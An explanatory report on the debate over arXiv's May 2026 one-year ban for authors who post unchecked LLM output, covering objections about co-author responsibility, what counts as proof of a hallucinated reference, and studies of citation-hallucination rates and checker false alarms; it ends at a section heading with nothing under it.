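# Researchers' objections to arXiv's May 2026 penalty for unchecked AI errors, and the replies

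## What arXiv announced and how researchers reacted

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is the largest preprint server, a website where researchers make papers public before, or without, peer review. It serves mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the chair of its computer science section, announced a standard penalty for authors who submit text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, and plainly have not checked it. They lose the right to submit for a year, and after that arXiv takes their new papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Many researchers approved. Others thought the penalty too heavy for a single slip, or unfair to co-authors who could not have caught it, and some doubted that arXiv could apply it evenly.

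### What arXiv checks, and how an LLM invents a reference

arXiv dates from 1991 and by January 2026 held nearly 3 million manuscripts, according to Library Learning Space (2026). It is growing fast. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's own blog, gave 20,569 submissions for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The count for October 2026 was 42,000, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported, even though arXiv had just limited each author to two new papers a month.

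Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field, check each submission before it goes public. They decide whether it is in the right category and of scholarly interest, and they can reject it if it lacks originality, contains plagiarism or falsified content, or is carelessly prepared, including its references. They do not referee it or tell authors whether the argument or data hold up, so a paper can pass moderation and still be wrong.

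Posting on arXiv matters to a researcher's career. Reese Richardson, who works on research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv has arguably begun to displace journals and conferences in computer science and AI, so a complete paper there can bring status by itself.

The errors at issue arise because an LLM writes text piece by piece, each time picking something likely to follow what came before. A bibliography entry follows a regular format of surnames, year, title, journal and often a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign). A model can fill in all of these plausibly for a paper that does not exist, and the result is called a hallucinated reference. A model can also cite a real paper but get the authors, year or journal wrong, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations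 in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) classifies as a separate kind of failure. That paper cites a test of 13 LLMs that found hallucination rates from 14% to 95%, so the risk depends a good deal on which tool an author uses.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) explains that readers can hardly tell such references from real ones without looking them up, because they have the right format and suit the surrounding text. In a typical case, reported in a *Nature* feature (2026), the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. Search tools that retrieve actual papers and verify each citation with ordinary code almost never invent one, according to the librarian Aaron Tay, who tested 100 references.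 They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit by Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others, was already published by May 2026. It estimated that four large repositories had 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 alone.

### The five posts of 14 May 2026

Dietterich (2026) announced the penalty in a thread of five posts on X, beginning at 19:03 UTC on 14 May.

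In the first post, he wrote that each author who signs a paper takes responsibility for everything in it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". He attributed this to arXiv's Code of Conduct.

In the second, he listed kinds of error ranging from inappropriate language, plagiarism and bias to mistakes, incorrect references and misleading content. If an AI tool produces any of these and they end up in a paper, the authors are responsible.

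In the third post, Dietterich wrote that arXiv had "recently clarified" its penalties, which apply when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors didn't check what an LLM had produced for them. He said such evidence means arXiv can't trust anything else in the paper.

The penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv, after which a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept the author's later papers before arXiv will host them.

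The last post gave hallucinated references and meta-comments as examples of the evidence. Meta-comments are remarks by an LLM to its user that someone forgot to delete. Dietterich quoted two, an offer to revise a 200-word summary and a note that the figures in a table are only illustrative and need replacing with real experimental results.

Readers have often confused the second and third posts. Under the second, authors are responsible for an incorrect reference, but it brings a ban only if it proves, to the standard set in the third, that nobody checked what the LLM produced. Times Higher Education missed this distinction on 20 May when it reported that incontrovertible evidence of any item on the list, including "errors" and "mistakes", leads to a ban. That would be a far harsher rule than the one Dietterich posted.

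His thread gave no end date for the peer-review condition. Ars Technica (2026) called the condition permanent, while the physics blog 4gravitons (2026) took it to cover an author's next few papers. The second reading was closer to what Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said arXiv imposes the condition in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed submissions.

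Two days after the thread, Ha (2026) noted in TechCrunch that the penalty does not ban AI from research, and The Next Web specified that authors may still use LLMs to draft, edit or analyse. arXiv's policy asks them to report any significant use, as they would with other sophisticated instruments or software. Boboris confirmed in October that AI remains a permitted tool.

### An old responsibility and a new penalty

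Most of the material in Dietterich's first two posts was more than three years old. arXiv adopted its policy on generative AI on 31 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Library Learning Space (2023) and UKSG (2023) reprinted it. Under the policy, authors must report significant use of text-generating AI, may not list a program as an author, and "each individually take full responsibility" for all of a paper's contents. On 12 February 2023 the blogger telescoper (2023), in *What should it mean to be an author of a scientific paper?*, quoted the responsibility clause and the same list of errors that Dietterich posted in 2026. TechSpot was therefore wrong to present the clause as part of an updated code of conduct.

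The clause is in arXiv's moderation rules. Dietterich named the Code of Conduct as its source, but the Code has only more general language about being accountable and following arXiv's policies.

The penalty is much harder to find in writing. In November 2026 arXiv's moderation rules still contained the responsibility clause but didn't mention a one-year ban for breaking it, and neither did the Code of Conduct. The Code's enforcement page lists suspension of submission rights as a possible measure, with no fixed length and no reference to AI. The moderation rules also allow arXiv, in some cases, to restrict an author to work that a conventional journal has already published. Both parts of the penalty therefore have some basis in arXiv's general rules, as measures it may choose to take. Dietterich announced a fixed combination of the two, for one kind of evidence and at the first offence.

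arXiv's own people describe the change as one of enforcement. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv had long penalised various breaches of its code but had no standard sanction for misuse of generative AI until recently, and that it was now publicising the sanction as a deterrent. Sigurðsson's account to CERN Courier was similar: the policies on content and scholarly standards were already there, and the recent internal discussions had been about applying them consistently to AI-generated material.

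In *A few thoughts on #arXivgate* (2026), Luis Pedro Coelho, who has worked in both computer science and the life sciences, accused arXiv of presenting a sweeping change as a clarification. He also argued that requiring peer review before posting contradicts the idea of a preprint. He has a point about the presentation. The responsibility was old, as arXiv maintained, but it had no stated consequence before, and few authors could have guessed that neglecting it would bring a year's ban.

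arXiv had already made peer review compulsory for some papers. On 31 October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that LLMs had made them easy to churn out, as 404 Media reported. On 21 January 2026 it also began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Until then, an email address from a university or similar institution had been enough for a first submission. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026), writing for *Science*, that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

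Those two measures added a requirement for everyone in a category, including careful authors. The May 2026 rule doesn't affect careful authors, but it penalizes named people for something they have already submitted. That probably explains much of the heated reaction.

### The reaction, from May to July

Replies on X began the same day, and the early ones were friendly. Bruce Lambert called the approach "perfectly reasonable and defensible", and the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked arXiv to enforce it strongly. Doubts soon followed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether he would be banned if somebody put his name on an AI-written paper without telling him. Pierre Colmez said the rule would be "a lot of fun" in fields with very long author lists. Justin Angel predicted that arXiv would apply it selectively, according to institutional privilege and personal fame. Dietterich conceded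 that the process could have biases and invited researchers to study them. These first replies briefly raised most of the objections that critics developed over the following weeks.

In an early copy of the thread, the first post had 623,215 views and 4,163 likes, a large audience for a notice about moderation. A few months earlier, arXiv's administrators had described about 45 critical comments on a blog post about English-language submissions as record pushback, according to Physics Today (2026). The likes are poor evidence of support for the ban, though, because a like can mean several things and the first post dealt only with responsibility. The fourth post, which stated the penalty, had 207,132 views and 1,645 likes.

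The next morning, 15 May, Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) described the target as obviously AI-generated work, as did Cole (2026) at 404 Media a few hours later. This made the rule sound broader than it was, since an author can generate text with an LLM, check it and break no rule. Ars Technica asked arXiv's leadership that day to confirm the policy but had no answer by the time it published. On 16 May, Ha reported that Dietterich had told 404 Media this was a "one-strike" rule, but that a section chair must confirm the evidence and authors can appeal.

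By 20 May the trade press had turned to whether the rule would work. Times Higher Education reported that research-integrity specialists broadly supported it. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it as a measure against paper mills (businesses that sell papers, authorship or citations), but Richardson doubted that arXiv could handle the number of cases. Inside Higher Ed ran the same report for American readers two days later as *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026). In the week after the announcement, Futurism published a less restrained article, *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026), which included several of the critics' posts on X and described the critics as "a vocal minority".

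The argument also spread to Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where users shared Dietterich's posts and news reports about them. On 22 May the blogger 4gravitons called the rule a good idea and thought this almost too obvious to need saying. Another blogger, Coelho, described a "backlash and backlash-to-the-backlash", said people were talking past each other, and blamed arXiv somewhat more than its critics.

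No survey measured researchers' opinions, so how they divided is unknown. *Nature* reported a "torrent" of comments in both directions and approval from many researchers. Futurism's "minority" may well be right, but it isn't based on a count, and people who reply to a post on X are a poor sample of the people who submit to arXiv.

In June the dispute became part of a larger one about how severely to punish bad research practice. Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, published in Times Higher Education on 15 June, discussed the arXiv rule alongside new measures elsewhere, including funding clawbacks recommended in Vietnam and a plan by India's main research funder to make applicants declare their retractions. Grove also reported that James Miller, an economist at Smith College who had argued against the ban, was called a "fraud" and a "pathetic loser" in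 exchanges on X, and that one critic promised to file a formal complaint with his employer.

arXiv's fullest public explanation, Sigurðsson's in CERN Courier, appeared on 23 July, ten weeks after the thread. Until then researchers had been arguing mainly over five short posts and whatever Dietterich added in replies and interviews.

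## What the critics rejected: responsibility, checking or punishment

Dietterich's thread combined an old principle about responsibility with a new penalty, and people who objected to the penalty often sounded as if they objected to the principle. Wilkins interpreted them that way in Futurism, writing that a vocal minority of academics wanted to produce original research with AI and yet be "immune from any hallucinated claims or data". He quoted three of them, none of whom asked for such immunity in the quoted posts: James Miller, an economist at Smith College; Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands; and Neal Amin, a former neuroscientist who founded a biotech company.

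### Three separate claims

The argument was really about three claims:

1. Responsibility: authors answer for what their paper says.
2. Checking: each author must personally check all of it.
3. Punishment: arXiv should ban an author who fails to do so.

An author can accept responsibility for a paper's errors without accepting a duty to check every part of it. Suppose a doctor, a statistician and a programmer write a paper together, and the doctor supplies some references in Japanese, which the other two can't read. If one of the cited articles turns out not to exist, all three have to answer for it. They owe readers a correction, they may have to withdraw the paper, and their reputations will probably suffer. But that doesn't mean the other two should have checked references they couldn't read. People often answer for work they have delegated, as a newspaper editor does for articles she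 hasn't fact-checked herself.

A critic can also accept that authors are responsible for their papers and should check them, but still reject the ban. A sole author who leaves a chatbot's remark in an appendix has plainly failed to check, and he has nobody else to blame. But arXiv could just reject the paper, or warn him and ban him only if he does it again. Justifying a year's ban takes a further argument, such as that it deters other people or saves the moderators work.

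"Checking" a reference can also mean either confirming that the cited work exists or confirming that it supports the sentence citing it. An author can usually confirm that the work exists with a short search, even if it is in a language she doesn't know, but she has to read it to confirm that it supports her sentence. One could reasonably expect every author to search for the cited works without expecting every author to read them. A search would catch hallucinated references, the example in Dietterich's thread.

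arXiv's own position doesn't quite match the three claims. Dietterich wrote that each author takes full responsibility and that arXiv bans authors when "the authors did not check". He didn't write that each of them must check everything, and one careful author can be enough to keep the whole group out of trouble. But if nobody checks, all of them face the ban, so an author who wants to be safe has to go through the whole paper or trust that a colleague has done it. Miller's question on X, whether arXiv now expected "every author to check every citation", was therefore a reasonable inference about the rule's effect, though Dietterich's posts set no such duty.

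arXiv also separates responsibility from punishment when it has to. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv typically holds all consenting co-authors jointly responsible, but that it wouldn't suspend the entire author list of a team of thousands.

### What Futurism's three critics said

Miller accepts that authors are responsible but rejects the ban and the idea that every author must check everything. Ambrogioni agrees that leaving a prompt in a paper is a "sloppy" mistake but rejects the penalty as "way too strict", and doesn't say who must check what. Amin rejects the penalty as an overreaction and, in the quoted post, doesn't give a view on responsibility or checking.

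Miller's view is the best documented, because he explained it to Grove a month later. He said that "people should think less of authors who include AI-generated references", which is a real consequence in a profession that depends on reputation. As a student he had edited the *Stanford Law Review* and spent days checking citations, and he still thought it was important to get them right. But he didn't think relying on a chatbot for them showed someone to be a "failed or deceptive scholar".

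Neither part of Futurism's description fits well. The first is that these academics wanted to write original research with AI, but none of them says so in the quoted posts. Ambrogioni wrote that errors can slip in with any tools, and Miller's example of a citation that one author can't verify would arise just as easily without AI. Miller does admire what LLMs can do, and told Grove that they already produce better papers than many academics do, but made that comment in June, after Futurism's article.

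All three critics opposed the ban, but they didn't necessarily want authors to be immune from all punishment. "Too strict" is a complaint about degree, and the loss of reputation Miller mentions is an informal penalty.

Futurism also left out context that made the critics easier to understand. Wilkins mentioned the ban of up to a year but not the peer-review condition that follows it. Ambrogioni was evidently objecting to that condition when he called it absurd to respond permanently to one-time sloppiness, and his complaint looks hysterical without it. Under the headline, Futurism quoted Miller's question about checking every citation but left out his follow-up about languages and technical material, which made him seem shocked that references should be real at all. The headline said academics were "now" responsible for AI hallucinations, but arXiv's policy had held them responsible since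 January 2023.

In fairness to Wilkins, Miller's question does read like a refusal on its own. Responsibility also means little if nobody has to check anything and nothing happens when they don't. None of the three critics proposed a milder penalty in the posts that Futurism quoted, though doing so would have been the easiest way to show that they weren't asking to be excused.

### Whether anyone denied responsibility

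No critic named in the press coverage, on the blogs or in the early copy of Dietterich's thread outright denied that authors are responsible for what their papers say.

Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, came closest. He supported Miller on X, writing that a referencing mistake is "no big deal" if the discovery is correct, and that good scholars shouldn't waste their talent on page numbers. He gives checking little weight, but his condition that the discovery be correct still leaves the author answerable for the main result. A wrong page number is also a much smaller error than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

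Coelho objected to arXiv's clause making each author answer for everything in a paper. He thinks responsibility should go to "those who have the power to change things", with somebody still answering for every part of the paper. He also believes that scientific fraud should sometimes lead to jail.

Other critics accepted the principle explicitly. Minas Karamanis, commenting under the post by 4gravitons, wrote that people who put their names on a paper are responsible for what's in it, including the references, and that this "shouldn't be controversial". He worried about fair enforcement. In an article that ScienceAlert (2026) republished from The Conversation, Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, called sanctions for reckless use of AI a good idea, but thought it harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of people for one author's reference. He considered it reasonable to hold each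 author responsible for the whole paper when there are only two or three.

The early replies to Dietterich were mostly about other issues, such as bias, long author lists and people being named on papers without their consent. Felipe Herrera, for example, called the rule positive for arXiv and asked for a step in which co-authors confirm their authorship. Neither Futurism nor Times Higher Education named anyone who claimed a right to publish hallucinations without being held responsible, though someone on X may well have done so, given how many people joined in.

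### The general case for accountability

4gravitons made the simplest argument for accountability, writing that people shouldn't post a paper if they don't endorse its content. arXiv doesn't referee papers, so at first a reader has little to rely on except the authors' endorsement, and doesn't have even that if the authors haven't read the paper.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, gave a more qualified version on Bluesky. According to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, he considered it sensible in the short term to hold people accountable for their use of AI in research, but thought that fully autonomous science might need a different arrangement. A chatbot can't lose its reputation or issue a correction, so if the people who used it don't answer for its errors, nobody does. But if AI systems came to do research that no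 person followed closely, readers would learn much less from a human signature.

Dan Roy, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, argued that it takes less work overall if authors vet their papers before posting them. Suppose it takes an hour to look up every reference in a paper. One author can spend that hour before posting. Otherwise, each reader who wants to rely on the references has to spend it, and a volunteer moderator may have to as well. The authors also probably know which references came from a chatbot, so they can check them faster than anyone else.

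This is a strong argument for checking before posting, but a weak one for making every author check everything. If 20 co-authors each spend an hour on the same references, most of those 20 hours are wasted. Miller made a similar complaint to Grove, saying that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. Roy and Miller could both be right if authors are obliged only to make sure that one of them has done the check.

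Neither Mollick's argument nor Roy's shows that a one-year ban is the right penalty. Both are equally compatible with a warning, or with a ban for a second offence. Nature reported Dietterich's view that researchers trust LLM output too much and spend too little time analysing it. That view is relevant to the penalty because a researcher who trusts a tool too much may need some external reason to look again, but it doesn't establish how severe the penalty has to be.

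### How the two sides misunderstood each other

The mathematician Thomas Bloom pointed out that some readers had mistaken the rule for a ban on AI. Two early replies to Dietterich support this. One user agreed that research needs reliable data and references but objected to a "quarantine of modern language tools". Another, Daniel Tan, thought the rule had to be a joke because arXiv itself uses AI tools to classify papers. Both objections would be reasonable against a ban on AI, but the rule doesn't ban it.

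Some of the coverage made this mistake easier to make. 404 Media's headline referred to researchers who "submit AI slop", and Coelho described the policy in the same terms. The Next Web's headline was more accurate, referring to papers that researchers "did not bother to read". Tay, writing for a university library in Singapore, mentioned the failure to check the manuscript in his heading.

Coelho blamed both sides for the confusion. He accused arXiv of going back and forth between a general principle and a rule for only the most egregious cases. This is fair, since the thread begins with responsibility for every kind of error and ends with two examples of gross carelessness. He thought the critics had done a terrible job too. He believed they mainly objected to holding all co-authors equally responsible, but had put it so badly that they seemed soft on AI slop and "not willing to take responsibility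 for anything", which is roughly how Futurism interpreted them. He still blamed arXiv more, because an institution should meet a higher standard than "a bunch of Twitter posters".

The two sides also had different offenders in mind. The economist Joy Buchanan, on the blog Economist Writing Every Day (2026), worried that she might miss one error and never be able to post a working paper again. She quoted Sigurðsson's reply to such complaints, which said that the public doesn't see what arXiv rejects and that some of it is "really really egregious". He said the extra consequences were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again. The penalty may be reasonable for people who keep submitting junk and still give a careful economist good reason to worry.

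Buchanan wrote that researchers discussing the rule online had at first seemed happy with the one-year ban, but some became nervous when she pointed out that the peer-review condition amounted to a lifelong ban on using arXiv for preprints. Sigurðsson's later statement that arXiv typically lifts the condition would presumably have calmed some of them. Her account is one person's impression, but it suggests that part of the early approval was for the one-year ban alone.

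### The treatment of Miller

Miller faced the worst hostility. Grove reported that people on X also called him "dishonest" and said he represented everything bad about his "bullshit discipline". The critic who promised to complain to his employer also suggested that Smith College review his tenure, the job security meant to let academics voice unpopular opinions. Miller had expressed an opinion about a penalty, and Grove mentioned no hallucinated references in his papers.

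Miller told Grove that the real reason for the outrage was that academics were "terrified" that AI would soon make them obsolete. Some of them may be, but even if Roy were, that would not weaken his argument about cost.

A commenter on Grove's article disagreed with Miller "fundamentally". The commenter thought authors should of course check every reference and found arXiv's penalties reasonable, but called the insults inexcusable and said that people who couldn't debate the merits should keep quiet.

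## What counts as proof that authors did not check AI output

Dietterich's standard requires "incontrovertible" evidence that something in the paper came from an LLM and that the authors failed to check it. Sigurðsson's wording for CERN Courier, "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", leaves out whether anybody checked. Both gave examples, but neither defined a hallucinated reference, and a reference can be wrong in many ways.

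### Which errors qualify

In the table below, the answers marked "yes" come from Dietterich's own examples. The others are inferences from his standard.

| What a moderator finds | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A reference to a work that doesn't exist | Yes |
| A real work with a wrong year, page or journal | No, because people and databases often make the same errors |
| A real title with invented authors | Probably, if most of the names are wrong |
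| A real work that doesn't support the claim | No, because people misread papers too |
| A meta-comment | Yes |
| Made-up data with an LLM's note to replace them | Yes |
| Made-up data without such a note | Not without further evidence |

Wrong details in a reference don't prove that authors failed to check AI output, because such errors have too many innocent causes. Tay points out, for example, that Google Scholar sometimes merges two versions of a paper, and anyone who then clicks its "Cite" button gets a slightly wrong reference.

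Miller thinks the rule targets the wrong error. He told Grove that hallucinated references are so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature, and that citing a real work for something it doesn't say is "much worse". He may be right about the harm, since a reader who looks up a fake reference finds nothing, while one who finds a real paper may accept the claim without checking it. But arXiv needs errors that it can prove. Two experts can disagree about what a paper shows, and authors misrepresented their sources long before chatbots. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2021 analysis that found such misrepresentation in computing education research.

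Made-up data are probably the most damaging item in the table, but readers can rarely detect them from the numbers alone. Dietterich's example counts as proof because the LLM's note is still in the paper. Even then, an author might have put in the real numbers and forgotten to delete the note. A moderator could settle that by asking for the data.

### Real titles with invented authors

Many hallucinated references are partly real. Denny and colleagues looked for them among 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They checked 464 suspicious ones by hand and found provably invented details in 30. Thirteen matched no publication. The other 17 had a real title but at least one wrong author, and seven of those also had at least one correct author. One reference gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but credited it to three prominent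 researchers who hadn't written it.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a hallucinated reference:

- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count works that don't exist and author lists that are substantially wrong. They leave out wrong years, wrong venues and small differences in names.
- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compare only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes their test.
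- Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, distinguish 14 types of error. They tested software that checks references, and found that the best-performing program changed depending on whether they counted real works with inaccurate details.

Kim and colleagues conclude that conferences and journals haven't agreed on a definition, and they call for one. The definition by Russinovich and colleagues would suit arXiv best, because it excludes most of the errors that careful people make. If arXiv adopted it, authors could work out in advance what would get them banned.

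### Copied references, human mistakes and changed titles

An author might copy a fake reference from the bibliography of another paper, whose authors got it from a chatbot. He has failed to check the reference, but he hasn't used an LLM and may not know that anyone did. Dietterich's wording refers to authors who "did not check the results of LLM generation", and it is unclear whether that includes the results of someone else's LLM. A moderator would see the same fake reference whether the author had copied it or generated it himself. The author's best defence on appeal would be to point to the paper he copied from.

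Copying of this kind is common. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited a 2020 machine-learning paper, AugMix, under a title it never had. They traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. In their survey, 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting references in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format, without checking them.

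People can also cite non-existent works without using an LLM. Xu and colleagues found such a citation in a paper from a 2022 security conference held before ChatGPT's release. That paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference, but that conference's complete proceedings contain no such paper. The researchers suspect that some untraceable references are to internal or restricted documents that outsiders can't find. The British Educational Research Association, which in May removed 19 papers over suspected AI-generated references, told Grove that referencing errors are "not always an indicator" of AI use.

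Miller, who had recently had a stroke that affected his dominant hand, said he could see how an author might also leave in a flawed citation by accident, thinking he had deleted it when the keyboard hadn't registered it. That author would have checked the LLM's output and found the fake, but the paper would look as if he hadn't. This must be rare, but it shows that even a reference that an LLM certainly invented isn't quite proof that nobody checked it.

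Changed titles are much easier to deal with, because arXiv can look up the old title in its own records. Authors often rename a paper between the preprint and the published version, so a correct reference to the preprint can seem to cite a paper that doesn't exist. No author should face a ban for such a reference.

A fake reference is good evidence that nobody looked the work up, but weaker evidence that an LLM invented it. Several fakes in one bibliography are stronger evidence of an LLM, particularly if the same invented names recur.

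### Prompts and remarks left in the text

A meta-comment proves that somebody used an LLM, but Ambrogioni, whom Wilkins quoted, objected that it may be weak evidence about the quality of the paper. He considered false citations more serious than "harmless copy pasting editing mistakes", and argued that a long paper always has some chance of a copy-paste error in its supplement, even if the work is good.

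The blogger 4gravitons replied that leftover commentary is a sign that the authors didn't read the paper before posting it. The blogger also doubted that anyone could break the rule by accident without copying and pasting directly from an LLM. Karamanis answered that many people he knows don't copy and paste, because they write their papers directly with Claude Code, an AI agent that can edit files. This weakens the blogger's second point, since an agent can put a stray remark into a file without the author handling the text. But an author who works this way has even more reason to read the final version.

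Ambrogioni is surely right that a chatbot's remark can be left in a good paper. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to shorten her summary, reads the new version carefully and approves it, then pastes it into the paper along with the chatbot's closing question about further changes. That question proves that nobody read the passage in its final form. Dietterich treats this as proof that the authors didn't check the LLM's output, but this researcher did check the summary, and the summary is fine.

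Unlike a leftover pleasantry, a note about placeholder data casts doubt on a paper's results. arXiv could reasonably examine a paper more closely when it finds a pleasantry, and reserve the ban for remarks showing that some of the content was not checked. Dietterich does not make this distinction in his thread.

### How a search for fake references found 17% instead of 0.14%

Software that looks for fake references can make serious mistakes, as H. Kemal İlter found with his own study. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs were "phantoms" that led to no real work. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of the errors, İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), appeared in November and put the share of fabricated references at 0.14%.

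The first version had extracted the references from PDF files, which caused most of the trouble:

- The extraction often removed the space after a DOI, so the program joined the DOI to the words that followed it. The combined string led nowhere, and the program counted the reference as a phantom.
- Titles lost their spaces too and no longer matched the titles in databases.
- The program mistook pieces of tables and captions for references.
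- It found no references at all in 16 of the 50 papers.

For the new version, İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' LaTeX source files. This gave 9,281 references from all 50 papers, compared with 5,514 from 34 papers before. The new program looked up each reference by its DOI or arXiv number and, if that didn't confirm it, searched two large databases of scholarly works. It also compared titles with those of the first preprint version, in case a paper had been renamed. If a search failed for technical reasons, the program recorded the reference as unchecked rather than missing.

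The program confirmed 8,645 references. İlter then judged 326 doubtful ones individually, with help from the AI model Claude, and concluded that 13 of the 9,012 checkable scholarly references were fabricated. Two papers contained 11 of the 13.

None of the 939 phantoms reported by the original program turned out to be a fabricated reference. The new program automatically confirmed that 652 were real works, and another 208 matched nothing in any bibliography. The original program also missed all 13 fabrications, nine of which were in papers where it had found no references to check.

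Nine of the 13 fabricated references mixed details of real works with invented ones. Two of them gave the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted, so someone who only looked up the number would have thought the reference was correct. Another strange-looking reference credited a *Nature* article to "Jo, A.", which resembles the name of the article's illustrator, Pawel Jońca. İlter concluded that this error probably came from faulty database records and didn't count the reference as fabricated.

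The new figure covers only one subject over about four and a half months, and no second person checked the verdicts. İlter judged 280 of the 326 doubtful references without searching for each one separately. Four remained unresolved, but even if all four were fake, the rate would be only 0.19%.

### False alarms elsewhere

Xu and colleagues also found that their software flagged many valid references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the 2,530 references it had flagged. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 136 were real works with wrong details.

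Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose author names seemed not to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the papers themselves and wrong only in the publisher's data, where, for example, Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar". In Tay's test, the checker flagged seven references as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real.

Kim and colleagues measured how often checkers make this mistake. In their main test, 13 tools wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of valid references. The tool with the fewest false alarms only looked up DOIs, and it caught 22% of the fake references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the fakes but also flagged 15% of the valid references.

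Even wrongly flagging 15% of real works is far too many when fakes are rare. If Claude Opus 4.7 did equally well on İlter's 9,012 references, it would catch about 12 of the 13 fakes and wrongly flag nearly 1,400 real works. Kim and colleagues' own program, combined with an LLM, wrongly flagged only about 4%, but that would still mean more than 300 false alarms on İlter's references. They treat this result as a best case because they developed the program alongside the test.

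A flag from a checker is therefore nowhere near incontrovertible evidence. Somebody has to search for the work by hand, and even that may not settle whether it exists. The AI-detection company GPTZero had people review each of the 100 fake citations it reported in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) says they confirmed each one as a "probable hallucination". That is enough to question an author but falls short of arXiv's standard.

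### How often LLMs invent or corrupt references

Three studies from 2026 measured this in different ways.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. They checked more than 330,000 references and found that about half were invalid. Hallucination rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 in the middle at 51%. Turning on online search made no consistent difference, but the researchers did this through another company's service and may not have had access to the models' full search abilities.

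*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by M. Z. Naser of Clemson University, tested ten models without search on engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The share of references that were hallucinated ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work. These rates are probably a little too high, since a follow-up check found that eight of 75 references Naser's software had classified as hallucinated were real.

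Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch set an easier task in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. For each of 931 real papers in four fields, they gave three models with web search the title and lead author and asked for the BibTeX entry. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct. Accuracy was almost 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. After the models revised their entries using records from a tool that looks papers up in databases, 78.3% were completely correct.

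The kind of citation error depends largely on how an author uses an LLM. An author who asks a model without search to suggest references and checks none of them will very likely cite something that doesn't exist. An author who already has a real paper and asks a model with search to format the reference is more likely to get a wrong page number or a missing author, which shouldn't lead to a ban.

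Stronger models released since these tests probably invent fewer references. Miller told Grove in June that hallucinated references "won't be a thing in a few years, even months". But newer models aren't always better at this. In Naser's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

### Whether human errors should count too

Rex Douglass complained that arXiv punishes errors by AI but not errors by humans. Dan Goldstein replied that people who cite non-existent works without using AI deserve the same ban.

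Human error is common enough to matter. Xu and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the conference papers they studied had at least one invalid reference, and the first three of those years were almost entirely before ChatGPT. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. However, these figures include real works cited with badly wrong titles. Denny and colleagues, who counted only references with provably invented details, found none in papers from before 2025. People seem much less likely than LLMs to invent a convincing paper, even though they make other mistakes in references.

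Douglass's complaint doesn't apply to most errors. A wrong year or a misread paper shouldn't bring a ban under this rule, whether a person or an LLM made the mistake. Authors who deliberately make up a reference themselves can still be punished, because arXiv's general rules already allow it to reject falsified content and suspend people.

He has a better case about non-existent works that get into a paper by accident, because the fixed penalty covers only unchecked LLM output. Goldstein's answer would extend the penalty to these cases. Moderators would no longer have to prove where a fake reference came from, which they often can't do, but the rule would be harsher for anyone who copies a bad reference from a colleague or cites an internal report that nobody else can find. If arXiv took Goldstein's advice, it would need to let authors explain where a reference came from before it banned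 them.

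## Whether one fake reference discredits the whole paper

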